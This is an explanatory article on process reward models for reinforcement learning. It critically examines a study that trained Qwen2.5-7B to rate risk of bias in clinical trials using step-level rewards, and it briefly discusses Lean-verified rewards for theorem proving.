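During training, a program scores each step by comparing its name and answer with a reference. The reward is the weighted sum of these scores plus a score for the final rating. If the model follows the right three steps but gets one answer wrong, it loses part of the reward even when its final rating is right. Pronesti and colleagues call this a verifiable process reward model, though the scorer is a program, not a neural network.

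They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, with and without the step rewards. F1 here is the average over the three risk ratings, so rare ratings count as much as common ones:

| Test set | Accuracy, final rating only | Accuracy, with step rewards | F1, final rating only | F1, with step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CochraneForest | 81.5% | 87.9% | 70.2 | 76.7 |
| RoBBR, Cochrane reviews | 63.1% | 65.2% | 58.0 | 58.5 |
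| RoBBR, other reviews | 56.8% | 60.7% | 45.1 | 47.2 |

Pronesti and colleagues highlight the 6.5-point gain on CochraneForest in their abstract, but F1 rose by only 0.5 and 2.1 points on the other two sets. On CochraneForest, they also tried using two language models to judge the steps, alongside the reward for the final rating. They describe these judges as an improvement over rewarding the final rating alone, but their results show the reverse, with F1 scores of 56.1 and 53.4.

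Rewarding the steps without the final rating left accuracy at 40.2%. A model that answered every question correctly and applied the rule would have got nearly every rating right, so this one must have failed at one or both. The figures reported for the best model also conflict slightly. Its rating followed from its steps in 89.5% of cases, and both followed from them and was right in 75.0%. Even if the 10.5% of ratings that didn't follow from the steps were all right, accuracy would be only 85.5%, below the reported 87.9%.

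The reference answers are less independent than the rule, because Llama 3.1 405B wrote them after being given the correct final rating and told to justify it. Two master's students checked 20 cases and found every line of reasoning consistent and 96.7% of the step answers correct. With a sample that small, up to 14% of all cases could contain inconsistent reasoning, at 95% confidence.

A new trial would have no reference answers. A program could still check whether the rating follows from the model's steps, but someone would have to read the trial's paper to check whether the assignment was unpredictable. That reader could give a specific verdict, such as "The model's answer was that nobody could predict the sequence. According to the paper, patients alternated between groups, so this answer is wrong." A second reader could check this verdict against the same paper, without a success rate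 or any assumption about which policy will take the remaining steps.

Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, provides an even stricter standard in mathematics. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, a step is a tactic, a single command in a proof, and Lean's checks of the tactics provide rewards during training. The paper reports better results than with outcome rewards alone in most settings. A tactic that Lean finds valid may still lead to a dead end, so the check doesn't give the chance of completing the proof.
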